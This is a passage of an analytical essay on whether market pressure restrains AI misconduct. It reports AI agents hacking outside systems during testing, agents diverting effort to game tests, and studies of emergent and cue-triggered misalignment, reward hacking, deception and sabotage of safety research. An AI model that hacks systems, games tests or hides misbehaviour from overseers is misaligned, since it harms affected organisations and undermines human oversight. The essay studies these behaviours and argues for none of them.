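These figures make a mass departure of customers very unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller penalty. If the Hugging Face attack reduced OpenAI's sales by 5%, revenue without the attack would have been about $10.5 billion and growth about 58%. Nobody outside the company could have known that 50% growth was lower than it would otherwise have been, especially as OpenAI had also released new models and cut its prices. The price cuts might hide a penalty if some customers stayed only because they could pay less, although the press attributed the cuts to cheaper rivals.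 The Medicare breach became public only six days before the quarter ended, so the figures provide almost no information about its effect.

Anthropic is an imperfect comparison, because its agents had also broken into other organisations' systems and the two companies count revenue differently. Strong sales don't show that customers approved of OpenAI's conduct, since a company whose own data was never at risk might have cared about the attack but still found OpenAI's agents worth buying. A better test would compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before and just after each disclosure.

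### Pressure that did not come from customers

OpenAI held back while its sales were rising. It paused some training in August and again in September, and cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model failed to meet safety standards. OpenAI made these decisions because of what it found in its own systems, and customers who wanted the new model went without it. The company may have been trying to avoid later customer anger, lawsuits or new laws. Sam Altman also said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety, so investors felt some of the consequences too.

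Governments applied pressure more openly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman of his "extreme concern" and criticised the delay in notifying the government. A Senate inquiry asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026), and a separate parliamentary committee questioned Kwon. Australia is reviewing its own security and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

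Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now devotes a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to making models do what people intend, substantially more than before. OpenAI also said it was spending over $500,000 a day on searching old records for more incidents, which is about $46 million a quarter, or roughly 0.5% of its revenue from July to September. OpenAI can easily afford the search, but it didn't start until it had a reason to, and the first victims had to wait until then.

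The Australian government is considering whether to make companies report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome such a rule. It would also help the market, because customers would no longer have to rely on developers to publicise their own failures.

### Disasters too rare to learn from

A company can learn much more from an agent that loses a file every week than from one that works perfectly for years and then causes a disaster.

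Suppose an agent saves $100 on each task but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss. The average loss is $500 per task, five times the saving. A company that gives the agent 12,000 tasks a year still has an 89% chance of avoiding such a loss that year. If it does, it records a saving of $1.2 million, which gives it a reason to renew the contract.

A rival agent might save only $90 per task but be a tenth as dangerous. The damage it caused would average $50 per task, so it would be well worth using. Yet most companies that tried both would find that the more dangerous one had saved them more money, so their honest feedback would favour the worse product.

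Pooling experience can solve part of the problem. An insurer that covered 1,000 of these companies would expect about 120 disasters a year, and would have to charge each company an average of $6 million to cover them. Each company could then learn from its premium how large the risk was, which it couldn't learn from its own records. No company would pay $6 million to save $1.2 million.

PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, began offering some insurance of this kind in May 2025 through a startup called Armilla. The policies cover court claims against a business by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. According to the Financial Times, Armilla first assesses the model, and the policy pays only if the model does worse than expected. A chatbot that fell from 95% accuracy to 85% could trigger a payment. The buyer therefore gets an assessment from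 a competent evaluator with money at stake. But an agent that causes one disaster in 100,000 tasks, as its makers predicted, might not count as underperforming.

Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business may therefore discover after an accident that its ordinary liability policy doesn't cover the damage its agent caused.

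Insurance exclusions could strengthen market discipline if they made businesses more careful about which agents they used. They could also leave victims with a claim against a company that can't pay. Insurers worry most about a fault in one widely used model that harms thousands of clients at once. Covering more companies helps an insurer absorb separate accidents, but it increases the insurer's losses when the same fault affects many of them.

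### How prices might restrain an agent

A shared loss is also central to a model by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter asks whether prices could restrain an agent even when its owner can't control it.

Each company in the model gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for productive work and diverts the rest to a task the owner doesn't want, such as gaming a test. It cares about the company's profit, but also about its score on the unwanted task. If the agent diverts anything, it stops where

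m × R = ψ / (b₀ + b).

On the left side, R is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the share of profit the company expects to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit, where b is the amount already diverted, ψ is the weight the agent puts on its score, and b₀ controls how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

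Suppose every agent starts to divert more. Companies have less useful AI to combine with their workers, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so R rises and the agent has more reason to return to productive work. Pinter calls this price discipline. It limits diversion, but total output, profits and wages are still lower than they would have been.

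The shared disaster weakens this restraint. Its probability is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total capacity that agents divert and ξ is how dangerous diversion is. If the disaster leaves companies with a fraction ρ of their income, the expected fraction they keep is m = 1 − q + ρq. More diversion raises q and lowers m, so profit becomes less attractive to the agent. The agent's score on the unwanted task doesn't fall, because it can earn credit for passing a test even if a disaster later destroys the company's income.

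The economy can therefore settle into very different states with the same agents and technology. The table shows two of them, using Pinter's illustrative values, in which a disaster destroys 99% of income.

| | Little diversion | Heavy diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Extra profit from more useful work (R) | 0.205 | 1.05 |
| Share of profit companies expect to keep (m) | 86% | 2.3% |
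| Value of that profit to the agent (m × R) | 0.177 | 0.024 |
| Extra score from more diversion | 0.177 | 0.024 |

Useful work is about five times as profitable at the margin in the second state, so price discipline is strong. But companies expect to keep so little of the profit that the agent still diverts most of its capacity. There is a third state between these two, in which the agent diverts about 35%, but small changes in expectations would move the economy away from it.

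Companies in the model also tend to install too much AI when there is one industry and the feedback from shared risk is moderate. Each company ignores how its own agents add to everyone's risk, so a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. In Pinter's example with two industries, the market invests too little in one of them. Spending more on checking agents doesn't always help, because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable, but moving a little money from new capacity to checking does.

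The results depend on strong assumptions. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't enforce how it uses its capacity. The agent understands wages and profits, foresees how many workers the company will hire, and is too small to affect the economy. Most importantly, it cares about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore R, however high it rose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website were also working in OpenAI's tests and training, where they had no product to sell, so this kind of restraint could hardly have affected them.

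Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a shared disaster over a year and almost no extra diversion because of it. These results are reassuring only if the AI models' guesses are good, and Pinter acknowledges that the AI models largely assumed the low diversion. In some of their more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of disaster was 68% and 83%.

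Customers in the model never leave a badly behaved supplier. Pinter suggests that switching between AI providers could be another source of discipline, but leaves that question to future research. The model also shows why a few large providers might behave differently from many small ones. A single controller running agents at many companies would give more weight to the shared risk, but it would also gain from the lower wages that diversion causes, so diversion could rise or fall.

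### Agents that control physical equipment

PocketOS took two days to recover a database. But nobody can restore a damaged turbine or a poisoned water supply from a backup, and the people harmed may not be able to switch suppliers.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise operators to ask whether they need AI before installing it, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure equipment fails safely if the AI goes wrong. They also say large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology.

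An operator can follow this advice before anything goes wrong, whereas Replit separated its customers' databases only after an agent had deleted one. But the guidance is voluntary. A water company that ignores it will probably save money for years, and its customers can't switch to another supplier.

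## Does good conduct learned for one market carry over to others?

The AI model that a water company's engineers consult may also write software for banks, which can easily change supplier. If the banks' complaints push the developer to train a more honest model, the engineers will get a more honest model too. In this way, customers who can judge an AI model's work might protect people who can't.

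Good conduct learned for one market could carry over to others because developers rarely train a separate model for each product. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, runs both in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, largely determine how it responds. A change to GPT-5.5's weights could therefore affect someone asking ChatGPT about a rash as well as someone using Codex to fix a database.

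### Fixes that leave the model unchanged

Many fixes don't change the model's weights. Replit separated its customers' databases, Google changed which web pages its summaries could use, and Anthropic repaired Claude Code in April 2026 by undoing changes to the product around the model. Companies can also add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. These fixes are quick and cheap, but they help only one product. If an airline tells its chatbot to quote the refund page word for word, that instruction has no effect on a hotel's chatbot that uses the same model.

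Retraining a model takes longer but can improve every product that adopts the new version. Customers who use a different model may still not benefit. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four tiers of Claude, and correcting the most capable one doesn't correct the cheapest unless Anthropic retrains that too. Developers also make specialised models, such as the one Google built for tutoring.

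A developer facing complaints from one group of customers will often prefer a fix limited to that group, because it works sooner and is less likely to upset customers who were already happy with the model.

### How goblins got into a coding tool

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread from a consumer feature to a tool for programmers. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy". In training, OpenAI rewarded replies that suited this personality, and unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that used those words tended to score higher than answers to the same problem that didn't use them.

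The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many goblins in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, so training later models on earlier models' replies may have reinforced the habit.

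OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. The instruction stayed in Codex, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove it.

The goblin case is unusually good evidence of spillover because it comes from real commercial training. It also shows how slowly a developer may trace the cause. OpenAI first investigated in November 2025 because users complained that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar, but it found the link to the Nerdy personality only after releasing GPT-5.4. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, so if the reward had favoured something harder to measure, such as slight overconfidence, OpenAI might never have found out.

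No developer seems to have published an equally clear case in which a fix made for business customers improved a model's conduct with consumers. The other evidence comes mainly from experiments.

### What a model learns from insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a much more serious fault could spread. They gave GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

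*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The teaching case suggests that the model learned more from the apparent bad faith of the answers than from the faulty code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because customers are less likely to notice and report subtle errors.

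Wang and colleagues also looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after the bad training. The most influential pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a bad one. If so, training a model to behave well in one use might make it more likely to imitate a good character in all its uses.

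Repairing the damage took only 35 steps of training on secure code, after which 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%, so good conduct in one field largely undid the wider effects of bad conduct in another. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

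These experiments only loosely resemble commercial training. No careful developer would train a model only on thousands of bad answers, and mixing in good answers weakens the effect. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 75% of the code examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health examples were wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned.

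### Cheating in Anthropic's coding tasks

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to commercial conditions by using some of the coding tasks on which the company trains its own models. They first taught a model about ways to cheat on such tasks, either in its prompt or through made-up documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

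The researchers also measured conduct that the training had not rewarded. They asked the model about its goals, offered it chances to cooperate with malicious people, and gave it safety research work that it could sabotage. Misconduct increased in all three tests. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, point out that this misconduct appeared at about the same stage of training as the cheating.

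Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies were more effective. Anthropic could prevent the model from cheating, use a wider range of situations in safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The last method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the model from associating cheating with being bad, so that if it learns to cheat, it doesn't also learn to misbehave in other ways.

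Coding customers already press developers to stop models from gaming tests. If a developer responds by closing the loopholes in its training tasks, it may also prevent deception and sabotage that those customers never saw. I think this is the most plausible way market pressure in one use could make AI safer in others.

How much it would help is uncertain, because learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broader misconduct. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In 2026, researchers tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with publicly available models. Some models that learned to cheat also misbehaved elsewhere, though inconsistently. Others cheated habitually on coding tasks but showed almost no wider misconduct, even though the same models did become misaligned after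 fine-tuning on insecure code.

### When a fix hides the fault

A developer might think it has removed a fault when it has only stopped the fault from appearing in ordinary conversation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers in different proportions. They then asked the same questions as before, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

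| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, with the code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even a harmless cue, such as a hobby, could trigger misaligned answers. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Its answers to ordinary questions were fine, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

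Even after later training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat, a model trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a question contained cues from coding. Inoculation prompting didn't fully prevent misconduct either. Instructions that resembled the one used in training could trigger it, even if they meant the opposite. This happened less when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains its models.

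Betley and colleagues' earlier comparison was also less reassuring than it seemed, because GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code meant for teaching became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small and artificial, but the results fit Anthropic's finding that models given safety training on chat still misbehaved as agents. If a developer retrains a model because consumers complain that it lies to them, the model may become honest in chat but stay dishonest when it runs a company's software. The consumers would then have no reason to complain again.

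How far a habit spreads between products may also depend on how similar they are. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model in behaviours such as reward hacking while it played a role, for example "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". They scored how confined the behaviour was to that role. When they first trained the model to respond in the role much as it did by default, the behaviour spread further beyond it in all nine comparisons. For reward hacking, the score fell from 18.5 points to about zero for Playful Mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for Competitor.

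A coding assistant and a tutor that both sound like the default assistant will probably share more habits with each other than with a jealous boyfriend character on a companion app. People who use companion characters may therefore benefit least from good conduct that a developer trains for other customers.

### Good conduct from health conversations

The best evidence that good conduct can spread comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI. They continued training a model on the company's usual mix of reinforcement learning tasks, but replaced 5% of the mix with health conversations. In those conversations, they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about serious risks and openness to correction. A second model got the same amount of training on the usual mix alone.

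The first model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and significantly worse on only one. The table shows four of the tests, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning better conduct.

| Test | Usual training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not being deceptive in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
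| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The difference in the last row could be chance. The improvement in coding is more striking, since nothing in the health conversations taught the model to program honestly.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on good conduct in twelve fields, again using 5% of the mix. It did better on 44 of 53 tests. It refused more requests, but that doesn't explain the whole improvement. When the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It improved on 14 of the 16 tests that used real users' conversations, although by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

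This experiment resembles commercial training more closely than the others, since most of the training was OpenAI's standard mix. The model did no worse at science questions or programming, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to sell a less capable product. But it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% before, and customers might count that as a fault. OpenAI ran many of the tests itself, and other researchers can't easily repeat them.

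Some outside evidence suggests that good conduct can carry over. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that narrow training on ethical answers made a previously helpful-only model safer, even on kinds of requests left out of the training. But the set of ethical principles that worked best on familiar requests wasn't always the best on unfamiliar ones.

In one of OpenAI's comparisons, Jagadeesh and colleagues took the conversations from the twelve fields and rewarded a model for being generally helpful and following instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests of alignment and health, whereas rewarding good conduct improved results on seven. Customers mostly pay for models that are helpful and follow instructions, so market pressure might produce better products without making the models more honest. However, customers who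 insist on being told when a task has failed are asking for the kind of truthfulness that did spread.

Good conduct is also made up of separate qualities, and a model can have some without the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found an average correlation between the tests of about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. So a bank that finds a model honest about its code learns only a little about how the model treats a lonely teenager.

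### Whose complaints count most

When a developer decides which conduct to train, it has most reason to listen to the customers who bring in most of its revenue. At Anthropic, those are businesses. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that about $3.8 billion of the company's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by use, and $789 million, or 17%, from subscriptions. According to Daily Sabah, businesses paying by use still provided most of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

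*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion in the nine months to the end of September. Each of the five paid an average of about $1.7 billion, as much as some 9 million people paying $20 a month over the same period. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending at any time. If one of the five threatened to leave over a fault, the company would have a very strong reason to fix it.

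Anthropic didn't name the five. If they are companies that build products on Claude, they may pass on complaints from millions of users, but they may also care most about price and speed. Amazon's and Google's cloud services handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, so some complaints have to pass through an extra company. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic and compete with it.

OpenAI's revenue has also been shifting from consumers toward businesses. Early in 2026, its finance chief said that consumers provided about 60% of revenue (The Daily Upside, *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*). By November, most of it came from businesses, according to Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (2026). Consumer revenue was still growing, but business revenue was growing faster.

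More than 70% of ChatGPT queries had nothing to do with work, though, according to OpenAI-backed research cited in ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans as AI giant targets 'practical adoption'*. The customers with the most financial influence therefore see relatively little of how the model treats people who ask about their health or their marriage. Those people still influence the model if OpenAI trains it on their ratings, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

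Advertising could instead push the model towards longer chats. OpenAI planned to show adverts only to people using ChatGPT free or on its cheaper Go subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. Two months after launch, the adverts were bringing in $100 million a year, about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in February. Revenue that small gives OpenAI little reason to make its main model worse for businesses.

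If advertising grows, OpenAI could try to encourage longer chats only in the free product, through its system prompt. But if it rewarded longer chats in training, the habit might spread to paying customers, judging by the goblins. A business that pays by use would soon notice if its coding agent became too wordy. Its complaints could protect free users too, provided that OpenAI changed the training and didn't just add an instruction to Codex.

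Even without advertising, how customers pay matters. A seller that charges by use earns more from long answers, while one that charges a flat subscription saves money on short ones. Neither has a direct financial reason to make an answer the right length, although customers can see the length and complain.

Developers seem to lose business when customers dislike a model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 on customers' dislike of three versions of Claude Opus and on a strong rival from OpenAI. This is one commentator's interpretation, and it concerns the models' usefulness more than their honesty.

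### Which faults could spread

A fault and its fix are most likely to carry over from one market to others when the fault is a general habit in the model's weights. A fault caused by missing information or too much access needs a separate fix in each product.

| Fault | Could a fix in one use help in others? |
|---|---|
| Cheating on a task or falsely claiming success | Plausibly, because experiments show both good and bad conduct spreading |
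| Flattery and overconfidence | Plausibly, but consumers' ratings may reward them again |
| Odd or irritating style | Yes, if the developer changes the training |
| Security holes in code | Mostly in other coding products |
| Manipulative goodbyes from a companion character | Less likely, because the role differs so much from the default assistant |
| A wrong refund policy or an overturned legal case | No, because the product needs better sources |
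| Permission to delete a live database | No, because the product needs tighter access controls |

Learning not to claim success falsely is the most promising case of good conduct carrying over from coding to other uses. Programmers can often catch false claims, businesses that pay for coding tools have a lot of influence, and a model that learns to admit failure in code may also admit that it doesn't know whether a mole on someone's skin is harmless. Avoiding security holes is a much less promising case because programmers rarely notice them, so there is little market pressure that could also benefit other users.
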